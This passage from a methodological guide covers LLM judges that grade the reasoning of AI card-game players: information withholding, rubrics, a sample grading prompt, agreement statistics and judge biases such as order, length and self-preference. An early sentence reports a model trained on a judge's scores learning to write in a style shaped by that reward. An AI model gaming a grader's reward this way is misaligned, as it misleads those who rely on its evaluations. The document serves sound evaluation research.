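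They also tried using a judge's scores as the training reward, with GPT-4o-mini grading each trace on the four criteria. The model learned to write in an informal, thinking-out-loud style. GPT-4o then gave this model's traces an average overall score of 2.25, compared with 3.42 for the model trained on checkable claims.

The study has no condition without the Stockfish summary, so it can't show how much the summary helped. Researchers could measure this for card games by grading the same traces with and without the solver's figures.

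### When information is missing

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) hid information from judges in tasks such as summarising news and answering questions from a source text. In one test, three judges had to say whether claims agreed with a source. They scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but its extra capability didn't make up for the missing source. The queen-nine trace has the same problem, because "Q9s" (queen-nine suited) looks normal to a judge that can't see that the cards are of different suits.

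Giving the judge more source material doesn't always help. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of the source was almost as useful as all of it, while a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints about error-free answers from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88. For poker, these results suggest giving the judge a short numbered list of facts about the decision rather than pages of solver output.

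Showing the judge a reference answer can even make its grading worse. References helped on questions with a single answer, but in news summarisation, where many summaries are acceptable, adding one correct summary removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from seeing the article. In card games, a question about the size of the pot has one right answer, but a mixed strategy allows several good actions, so a judge shown a reference answer that recommends betting may mark down a sound argument for checking. Listing every near-best action would be safer, much as the chess summary names five moves.

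Instead of supplying facts, the researcher can let the judge look them up. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that run code, search for documents and check claims before giving a verdict. Their gains over ordinary judges are uneven. A poker judge with an equity calculator could test a hand against whatever range the player had named, a calculation that nobody can prepare in advance. But the judge might enter the wrong range, so the researcher should save every query.

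### What to withhold

A sensible rule is to show the judge what the player knew and what a program can calculate from it, but nothing revealed later. What the player knew includes any notes and opponent statistics in its prompt. The judges that graded opponent reading in *Poker Arena* didn't see these.

The judge should not see the opponent's cards. King-ten has about 60% equity against a random hand but less than 20% against a pair of aces. If the opponent held aces, a judge that saw them might agree with GPT-4o that king-ten was too weak to play. Any equity figure given to the judge should also be calculated against a range of possible hands, not the opponent's actual hand. In Hanabi, the judge shouldn't see the player's own cards, because a play with a 5/8 chance of failing, based only on what the hints literally say, looks obviously right or wrong once the card is visible.

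Judges in other fields do receive hidden facts. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave their judge the decisive evidence and the correct verdict, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with human scores on 100 cases. This was fair because the agents could have found the evidence by opening the right pages, whereas a poker player cannot look at the opponent's cards.

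The judge should not see the result of the hand either. Outcome bias, which poker players call "resulting", is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by the information available at the time. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) examined judges that graded the work of AI agents. In the two judges tested for this bias, knowing how the task had ended changed the scores more than the evidence about how the agent had worked did.

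*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested a related effect in 11 models. Each model read about an agent that had chosen the more reliable of two tools, and wrote a lesson for future runs. In some cases the tool had failed by chance. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full record of both tools, and chose one. When the lesson followed a chance failure, the new session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and small or absent in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Lucky successes of the worse tool had no comparable effect.

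Telling the model to consider only what was known before the outcome reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Hiding the result is therefore safer than asking a judge to ignore it. Nakayashiki also cites a study in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility.

None of these experiments used card games, but a poker version would be easy to run. The judge would grade each trace twice, once with a record in which the player wins the hand and once with one in which the player loses. Any average difference between the two scores would be outcome bias. In ordinary grading, the record should stop at the decision, since later bets and the next hand's chip counts can also reveal the result.

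Showing the judge the player's action can also bias the grade. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of judges, in which they may overlook faulty steps and grade only the final result. A judge can check facts without knowing the action, so hiding it removes one source of this bias, although many traces name the action anyway.

The player model's name has no bearing on the quality of its reasoning, but a famous name could plausibly sway the judge. In paired comparisons, *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and both over answers labelled as a language model's. The experiment didn't use the names of particular models.

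Each criterion needs different information:

| Information | Factual accuracy | Strategic reasoning | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, betting, and the player's notes and statistics | Show | Show | Hide |
| Pot odds, and equity against a stated range | Show | Show | Hide |
| Legal actions | Show | Show | Show |
| Solver values for the actions | Hide | Show in a second run only | Hide |
| The player's action | Hide | Hide | Show |
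| Opponent's cards, result and model name | Hide | Hide | Hide |

The second run for strategic reasoning copies the two rounds of expert labelling, and shows how far the solver's values sway the judge.

### The form of the question

Giving the judge a written rubric can greatly increase the correlation between its grades and an expert's. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, the correlation was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it.

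Dai et al. and Kim et al. both used a separate call for each criterion. This costs more but prevents one grade from influencing the next. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that an earlier score for the same item sways judges, and that documents get lower scores when they follow highly relevant ones. Each trace should therefore have its own call as well.

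Smaller questions also make disagreements easier to locate. In *VADE* (2026), a judge and human reviewers graded 60 answers to finance and law questions using the same material. They agreed on 96.7% of the 632 individual items but on only 81.7% of whole answers, because one failed item failed the whole answer. Most items passed, which makes agreement by chance likely, so the kappas of 0.77 for items and 0.63 for whole answers are a fairer comparison.

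The scale should have only as many levels as the rubric can describe. Dai and colleagues' 0-to-2 scale can't separate a trace with one small slip from a trace with four. A 0-to-10 scale could, but only if the rubric explains how a 6 differs from a 7. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which tests judges on investment arguments before anyone knows the returns, identifies vague descriptions of score levels as a main threat to the results. A level described as "one false claim that could change the decision" is much easier to apply than one described as "major errors".

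Anchor examples, which are short passages with the correct score attached, can show the judge how to score cases that the description leaves unclear. Including a long, polished example with a low score and a brief one with a high score helps keep the judge from learning to reward length.

The judge should normally explain before it scores, so that the explanation can inform the score. Reasoning models are a partial exception, since they can work through the trace before they answer. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, asks for a short justification and then the score. Kim and colleagues ask for the score first and average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If the judge gives 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 3, they record 3.6. Neither study compares the two orders, so a researcher who cares about the choice should try both on pilot traces.

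Most card-game studies should grade single traces, because a comparison of two traces shows which is better but not whether either is good. Pairs are useful for comparing two models on the same decision. Krumdick and colleagues found that their judges agreed with experts more often on pairs than on single responses, but every pair contained one correct and one incorrect response, which made the task easier. They ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed.

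### Calibrating on pilot traces

Dai and colleagues reworded the criteria until the judge matched target scores on a few pilot traces, which is a good way to find unclear wording. For example, if the judge gives a score of 0 to a medium trace because of a rounding error, the rubric needs a rule for how much rounding is acceptable.

The researcher can't then test the prompt on the same traces. Suppose there are ten pilot traces, and any reasonable wording gets 70% of traces right. The chance that one wording gets all ten right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the researcher tries 20 wordings whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect result is 44%. That wording would still be right only 70% of the time on new traces. Real wordings make similar errors, so the chance would be lower, but a perfect result would still be misleading.

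*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends collecting an independent test set. A researcher could use 60 of the 180 traces proposed earlier to tune the prompt and keep the other 120 for the test. All traces about the same hand should go into the same group, and any trace used as an anchor example belongs with the tuning traces. If the researcher changes the prompt after seeing the test results, the next test needs new traces.

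Dai and colleagues used their three criteria to help filter examples of professional-style reasoning, then trained a model on the roughly 5,000 that remained. If the same judge later gives that model high marks, this may be partly because the model has learned to write the kind of reasoning that judge scores highly.

### Repetition and versions

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 helps others reproduce the grades but hides how uncertain the judge is. Krumdick and colleagues instead ran each judgement five times at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority verdict.

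Asking a judge the same question several times removes only the errors that vary between runs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that taking a majority of five votes raised the accuracy of one small judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes tended to be wrong together. A panel of different models can have the same weakness. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, describes three judges that agreed with each other more than three human examiners did, and points out that this doesn't show the judges agreed with the examiners.

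It is usually better to grade more traces than to grade the same ones again. Suppose scores on the 0-to-2 scale have a variance of 0.4 between traces and 0.1 between runs on the same trace. With 60 calls, the standard error of a model's average score is

- 20 traces, three runs each: √((0.4 + 0.1/3) / 20) = 0.15
- 60 traces, one run each: √((0.4 + 0.1) / 60) = 0.09

A small sample of traces, perhaps 30, should still get five runs each to measure the judge's reliability.

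Replacing the judge can change the scores more than any of these choices. In the chess study, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 would have lowered one average clarity score by two points on a five-point scale. Researchers should therefore record the exact model version, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and keep them the same for every player. If the provider withdraws that model version, researchers should regrade the old traces with the new judge instead of mixing the two sets of scores.

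### A sample prompt for factual accuracy

The prompt below was written for this reference and is untested, so it needs calibrating like any other. The judge has to give evidence before the score, and it isn't shown the player's action, the result or the opponent's cards. Choosing between 0 and 1 still takes some poker judgement, so those are the grades to check first.

> Check the factual claims in a poker player's reasoning. Rely on the numbered facts, even if your own estimate differs. Ignore the quality of the strategy, the style and the length.
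>
> F1. Rules, order of betting and legal actions: {rules}
> F2. Player's position and cards: {cards}
> F3. Shared cards: {board}
> F4. Betting so far: {betting}
> F5. Pot, price of a call and equity needed to call: {odds}
> F6. Equity, and the opponent's range used to calculate it: {equity}
> F7. Notes and statistics the player had: {notes}
>
> Reasoning to check: {trace}
>
> Step 1. Quote each claim about the rules, cards, betting, pot, price of a call, equity or an opponent's past play. Cards the opponent might hold are possibilities, not claims.
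>
> Step 2. Mark each claim "true", "false" or "cannot check", and cite the fact you used. Accept equity figures within 5 percentage points. For example, if the player holds the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, "Q9s" is false, because "s" means both cards have the same suit.
>
> Step 3. For each false claim, say in one sentence whether correcting it could change the player's decision.
>
> Step 4. Give a score. Claims marked "cannot check" do not affect it.
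> 2 = no false claims
> 1 = one or more false claims, but correcting them could not change the decision
> 0 = at least one false claim whose correction could change the decision
> If there is nothing to check, write "no score".

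## Measuring agreement with the reference labels

After settling the prompt, the researcher runs the judge on the test traces and compares its grades with the reference labels. The share of grades that match, which is the obvious measure, can be high even when the judge misses most of the faulty traces.

### Agreement, kappa and missed errors

Suppose an expert checks 100 traces for factual accuracy, passes 80 and finds errors in the other 20. The judge then grades the same traces:

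| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Expert finds an error | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of traces that get the same verdict from the judge and the reference labels, here (76 + 8)/100 = 84%. This is only four percentage points above the 80% that a judge would score by passing every trace.

Kappa corrects for this:

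kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if both graders kept their pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. The expert passes 80% of traces and the judge passes 88%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.728. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728) = 0.41. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

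*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a widely used scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". "Moderate" is generous for this judge, which catches only 8 of the 20 errors (40%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 61%). The interval is wide because only the 20 faulty traces provide information about missed errors. Kappa is also imprecise, with an approximate interval of 0.15 to 0.68.

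The judge also wrongly fails 4 of the 80 good traces, or 5%. Researchers should always report these two error rates, which they can later use to correct the judge's scores. The rates also have an advantage over kappa, which changes with the mix of traces. The next table shows the same judge, still catching 40% of errors and wrongly failing 5% of good traces, on three different mixes:

| Share of traces with errors | Raw agreement | Kappa |
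|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 84% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.35 |

A test set built to include many bad traces will give a different kappa from the model's ordinary output, even if the judge is equally good on both.

When almost every item has the same label, kappa can be close to zero even though the graders rarely disagree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1. AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which is low when one verdict dominates. Neither is much use for finding missed errors. On the 100 traces above, the judge that passes everything would get a PABAK of 0.60 and an AC1 of 0.76. It is better to report several measures together, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*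 (2026) does with raw agreement, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, and to include the table of counts so that readers can calculate others.

Raw agreement between 80% and 90% is common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 medical studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Similar agreement rates can correspond to quite different kappas. One study in the review has 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, while *Reliability without Validity* (2026) puts the kappa for 85% agreement on a popular chatbot benchmark at about 0.48. The healthcare review also warns that easy test sets can make a judge look more reliable than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human graders when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 on altered ones.

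### Scores with more than two levels

On a 0-to-2 scale, giving a 1 to a trace that deserves a 2 is a smaller mistake than giving it a 0. Ordinary kappa treats both as simple disagreements. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The usual quadratic version of weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two labels, so a one-level gap counts 1 and a two-level gap counts 4.

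Suppose an expert gives 30 traces a 0, 40 a 1 and 30 a 2. Judges A and B each use the three scores exactly as often as the expert and match the expert on 80 traces. On the other 20, Judge A is off by one point and Judge B by two. Chance agreement is 0.34 for both, so both have an ordinary kappa of 0.70. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is 1.20 per trace for both. Judge A's observed weighted disagreement is 0.20, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.83, while Judge B's is 0.80, which gives 0.33.

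With linear weights, where a two-level gap counts as 2, the figures would be 0.76 and 0.52. Researchers should choose their weights before seeing the grades and state which ones they used. Both versions also assume the levels are evenly spaced. In the sample prompt for factual accuracy, the score drops from 2 to 1 for one harmless false claim, but from 1 to 0 only for a false claim that could change the decision. Researchers who care mostly about the second kind of error should also report how many of the traces labelled 0 the judge also graded 0.

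Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, because it works with any number of graders and doesn't need every grader to score every trace:

alpha = 1 − (average disagreement within traces / average disagreement across all grades)

The numerator of the fraction measures disagreement between grades given to the same trace, and the denominator measures disagreement between grades drawn from the whole pool, regardless of trace. In the 100-trace example, the two grades for a trace differ 16% of the time. The pool contains 168 passes and 32 fails, so two grades drawn from it differ 27% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.27 = 0.41, the same as kappa to two decimal places. For ordered scores, the researcher replaces "differ or not" with a measure of distance. Alpha treats all graders as interchangeable, which suits a panel of experts better than a comparison between a judge and a reference label.

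Many studies report a correlation, which can hide the fact that a judge is consistently too harsh. If an expert gives only 1s and 2s, and the judge always scores one point lower, the correlation is perfect but the two never give the same score. Han and colleagues compared 54 judges with three experts on 1,994 answers to factual questions. The scores of 36 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Measured by kappa, nine of those 36 still agreed with the experts clearly less than the experts agreed with each other.

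### The two checks on ToolPoker's judge

Dai and colleagues validated their poker judge on 20 GPT-5 traces, all of which received the top score of 2. Their appendix reports no separate human scores, so the comparison rests on the assumption that every trace deserved a 2. If every trace did, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

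The result does let us be 95% confident that the judge wrongly marks down fewer than about 14% of such traces. A judge with a 14% error rate would get through 20 in a row without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). This limit may not apply more widely, because polished traces from GPT-5 may be easier to recognise as good than a terse but correct trace from a smaller model. Since the set contained no poor traces, the rate of missed errors could be anything from 0% to 100%.

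Their second check regraded ToolPoker's traces from limit hold'em with GPT-5 as the judge. The averages were very close to those from GPT-4.1-mini:

| Judge | Heuristic reasoning | Factual alignment | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.93 | 1.92 | 1.94 |

Average grades can match when the individual grades don't, so the matching averages that Dai and colleagues present as agreement between raters don't establish it. Suppose two judges each grade 20 traces and give eighteen 2s and two 1s, for an average of 1.90. If they give the 1s to different traces, they disagree on four of the 20, and their kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

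The traces also came from a single model that scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for the judges to differ. Traces from Qwen2.5-3B, which usually scored zero for factual alignment, would have been a harder test. Dai and colleagues could also publish both judges' scores for each trace so readers could calculate the real agreement.

### When judges agree with each other

Even model judges that agree on every trace may share the same mistakes. A legal study by Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, shows how far agreement between model judges can differ from their agreement with people. The study asked GPT-5.4 to assess recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then compared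 GPT-5.4's assessments with the court's own reasoning. They rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had covered each of four legal steps, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing.

The judges agreed with each other much more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, with rank correlations of 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human graders.

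The first half of that conclusion is sound, and measuring only the agreement between judges would not have revealed the problem. The second half is less certain because the students' ratings were an unreliable standard. Most were 4s and 5s, so there was little variation to predict. A standard formula for averaged ratings gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a single student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.09)/(1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a judge that measured the true quality perfectly would have a correlation of only about √0.23 = 0.48 with that average. A correlation of 0.33 looks much better against this maximum.

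The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts in the same order. A judge may therefore be good enough to compare group averages even if its grades for individual answers are unreliable.

The study also includes a case where kappa was low because one label dominated. The students agreed 97% of the time on whether GPT-5.4 had included a legal step at all, but nearly every step was present, so kappa was only 0.14.

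### How closely human graders agree

Researchers should find out what kappa two experts achieve on the same traces before deciding that a judge's is too low. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison from records of AI agents working on verifiable reasoning problems. GPT-5.6-sol and two people separately marked failed attempts for 17 types of error, such as going round in circles or checking an answer by a faulty method. After the researchers removed unsuitable cases, they had 42 attempts and 714 yes-or-no decisions.

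| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 86.8% | 0.47 (0.39 to 0.55) |
| Judge with human, averaged over the two | 88.0% | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.60) |

The two people's agreement with each other was no higher than the judge's kappa of 0.54, so that figure alone is not grounds for rejecting the judge. A judge can't agree closely with both people when they disagree so often. Human agreement is only an approximate ceiling, though, since a judge whose verdicts fall between two people's can agree with each of them more than they agree with each other.

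Matching the human figure doesn't make a judge accurate either. GPT-5.6-sol found 75% of the errors that one expert marked but only 55% of those that the other marked. If only one expert had supplied the reference labels, the judge could have looked fairly good or rather poor, depending on which expert it was.

Using a majority verdict reduces this problem, but it also changes what the agreement figure means. In a smaller exercise, three people and GPT-5.6-sol sorted 60 passages from the records by function, such as planning, reasoning or verification. Pairs of people agreed 63% of the time on average. The model agreed with individual people 76% of the time and with the majority 91% of the time. The 91% excludes five passages on which the people reached no majority, which were presumably among the hardest. Because the choice of reference can make agreement look much higher, researchers should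 say which one they used.

For poker, the ceiling on agreement will probably vary by criterion. Two experts should almost always agree on whether a trace misstates the player's cards. They may often disagree on whether an action fits a muddled argument, as in the king-ten trace. If their kappa for consistency is 0.5, the first step is to clarify the rubric, since a better judge can't fix a criterion that experts interpret differently.

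Zhou and colleagues also calculated their intervals in a way card-game researchers should copy. Their 714 decisions came from only 40 problems, and decisions about the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. They therefore resampled whole problems, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculated the agreement each time. A poker study would resample whole hands, so that ten traces about one river bet don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

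### Evidence from murder-mystery games

The closest comparison with human graders in a game of hidden information comes from murder mystery games, in which each player receives a character and some private clues. One player is secretly the murderer, and the others question everyone to work out who it is. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026) used judges for the two tasks that a program couldn't score. The judges graded explanations of the murderer's actions and motives out of 100 against a reference answer, and gave a score out of 10 for playing a character coherently and naturally.

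They compared DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human grades on 100 randomly chosen responses for each task:

| | Explaining the crime | Playing a character |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between judges | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Rank correlation of the judges' average score with human scores | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Agreement was higher on the task that had a reference answer, which fits the earlier finding that judges grade factual questions more accurately when they have one. Poker may be harder to grade than a murder mystery, which has a solution, because a poker trace can be sound without matching any reference answer.

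The paper also reports the distribution of differences between human scores and the judges' average. For playing a character, 14% of the scores differed by three points or more, a large gap on a 10-point scale. The published bands run from −1 to above 4. If these are signed differences, nearly all the large disagreements are in the same direction, which a rank correlation would not reveal.

The results are harder to interpret because Zhong and colleagues don't report how well human graders agreed with each other, so the 0.62 can't be compared with human agreement. They also don't report a kappa between judges and humans. The study is encouraging evidence that judges can rank responses to a hidden-information game roughly correctly, but it gives little reason to trust an individual score. None of the graded text was reasoning written before a move.

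### The alternative annotator test

No kappa automatically counts as good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the arbitrary cut-off with a practical question: would the judge represent the group of human graders about as well as one of its own members does? The test needs at least three people who grade the same items, and works like this:

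1. Leave out one person and keep the others as the reference.
2. For each item, see whether the judge or the excluded person agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well, and the share on which the person did at least as well.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, which allows for the judge being cheaper.
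5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts grade 100 traces. With the first expert left out, the judge and that expert tie on 80 traces, the expert does better on 12 and the judge does better on 8. The judge therefore does at least as well as the expert on 88% of traces, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 92%. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, so the judge has to beat 72%, which it does (p < 0.001). With their margin of 0.1 for crowd-workers, it would have to beat 82%, and 100 traces would be too few to show that (p ≈ 0.09). Because the margin can change the result, researchers should justify it and fix it in advance.

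When most traces deserve the same grade, the basic test can also pass a judge that catches no errors. If three experts agree that 90 of 100 traces are fine and 10 are faulty, a judge that grades every trace as fine ties with the excluded expert on 90 traces and loses on 10. The judge therefore does at least as well as the expert on 90% of traces, while the expert does at least as well as the judge on 100%. This difference of 0.1 is well inside the 0.2 margin, so the judge passes.

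Calderon and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a set of text summaries, where 89% of the human ratings for one criterion were 5 out of 5. A weak Mistral model passed the test on that criterion because its ratings were similarly lopsided. To correct for this, they weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. In the imaginary example, each faulty trace would count nine times as much as a good one, so the judge's share would drop to 50% and it would fail. Card-game researchers should use the weighted version unless good and faulty traces are about equally common.

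In the experiments, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, but success often depended on the criterion. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on shape. A model that judges poker reasoning should therefore be tested separately on each criterion in its rubric.

The two-expert labelling plan described earlier would need a small change, with the third expert grading every test trace instead of only the disputed ones. A project that can afford only one professional can instead test whether the judge matches the professional more closely than non-experts do. For poker, the non-experts could be keen amateurs.

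*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for projects in which different people grade different items. The test repeatedly draws three human grades for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by up to 10%. If the human grades have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if the increase stays within this limit in at least 95% of the draws.

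Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. One image dataset had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. They advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random could pass when people barely agreed.

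A judge that passes either test can reasonably stand in for one more grader from the same group. If all three experts share a misconception, such as thinking a particular bluff is too risky, a judge that makes the same mistake will also pass.

### Choosing the sample size and pass mark

The number of faulty traces matters more than the total, because good traces can't be used to measure how often the grader misses errors. Researchers should first decide the lowest catch rate they would accept, then calculate how many faulty traces they need to show that the grader meets it.

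Suppose the judge must catch more than 80% of faulty traces. A sensible pass mark is one that a judge with a true catch rate of exactly 80% would reach less than 5% of the time. The table gives the pass mark for three sample sizes, calculated from the binomial distribution:

| Faulty traces in the test | Judge must catch | Chance of passing if the true rate is 80% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
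|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1% | 36% |
| 40 | 37 | 3% | 86% |
| 60 | 54 | 3% | 97% |

Twenty faulty traces are too few, because even an excellent judge would usually fail. The 120 test traces proposed earlier would include about 40 faulty ones, which is enough to recognise an excellent judge most of the time but not a good one. A judge with a true catch rate of 90% would pass only 42% of the time. The calculation assumes that the traces are independent, so researchers need more if several come from the same hand.

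The same figures apply to good traces. If the judge passes at least 37 of 40, the researcher can be confident that it wrongly fails fewer than 20%. Both limits are necessary, because a judge that failed every trace would catch every error.

Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough for the alternative annotator test with a margin of 0.2, while a margin of 0.1 typically needed 100 to 150. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for their version of the test.

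Before running the judge, the researcher should write down the test set, criteria, pass marks, margin and what will happen if the judge fails. If the researcher keeps adding traces until the judge passes, each extra look at the results gives a poor judge another chance to pass by chance alone. If a judge passes on factual accuracy but fails on strategic reasoning, the researcher can still use it to grade accuracy and have experts grade the reasoning.

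## Finding the judge's systematic errors

A judge can pass these agreement tests and still favour certain traces for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, if most test traces are about the same length, a preference for long traces will barely affect kappa. That preference could still decide the ranking later, when one player writes three times as much as another. Each likely bias therefore needs its own test.

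### Order

In June 2026, *Reliability without Validity* reported on about 541,000 judgments made by 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers, raw agreement with people was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in the study by Dai and colleagues, agreed with people 83% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.43.

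The paper attributes the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer, tie). If they were equally common, 83% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. A more likely explanation is that the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Card-game researchers should calculate both figures on the same traces.

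The study also measured order bias, a preference for an answer because of its position in the prompt. The study gave each judge every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B differed from that rate by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Both were highly repeatable, with test-retest reliability of about 0.99, but this doesn't rule out order bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable.

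Stronger judges tend to have less order bias, but most still have some. In July 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reported that swapping the two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four older families of open models named a different winner after a swap in 55.4% of pairs. A judge that chose at random would do so in 50%, so order must have determined many of the verdicts.

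None of this applies directly to the card-game studies, because their judges don't choose between two traces. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) scored each response in its own prompt to avoid order effects. Single grading may have its own order problem, though. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias in rubric-based judging, which could make the order of the score levels matter. The researcher can grade the same traces with the levels listed from 0 to 2 and then from 2 to 0, and check that the average score doesn't change.

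### Length

A judge may treat length as a sign of thoroughness. In the 21-judge study, however, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was almost zero (below 0.011) for every judge. That result comes from one prompt for comparing pairs of chatbot answers, and the paper warns against applying it to other rubrics.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each one. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since completeness was one of the criteria and a longer answer can cover more.

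Padding gives a cleaner test because it adds length without adding content. In the July 2026 audit, attaching the same generic, harmless text to answers revealed a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. These judges were also comparing pairs.

Length could easily affect single grades too, and poker players vary widely in how much they write. Some write several paragraphs before acting, while the players in *Poker Arena* sent two or three sentences. A researcher can measure a judge's length bias by adding true but irrelevant sentences to traces, such as a restatement of the rules, and calculating how much the average score rises.

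### A judge's own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own writing higher than it deserves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that judges favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was linked to how well they recognised the summaries as their own. But a judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared the judge's scores for its own answers with reference scores for the same answers.

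In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also found that a judge is usually wrong on questions it finds hard, and may be guessing rather than favoring itself when it votes on them. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how much less likely the judge was to vote for it. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. Some judges still showed a clear bias. On one set of general questions, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance of winning, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the control.

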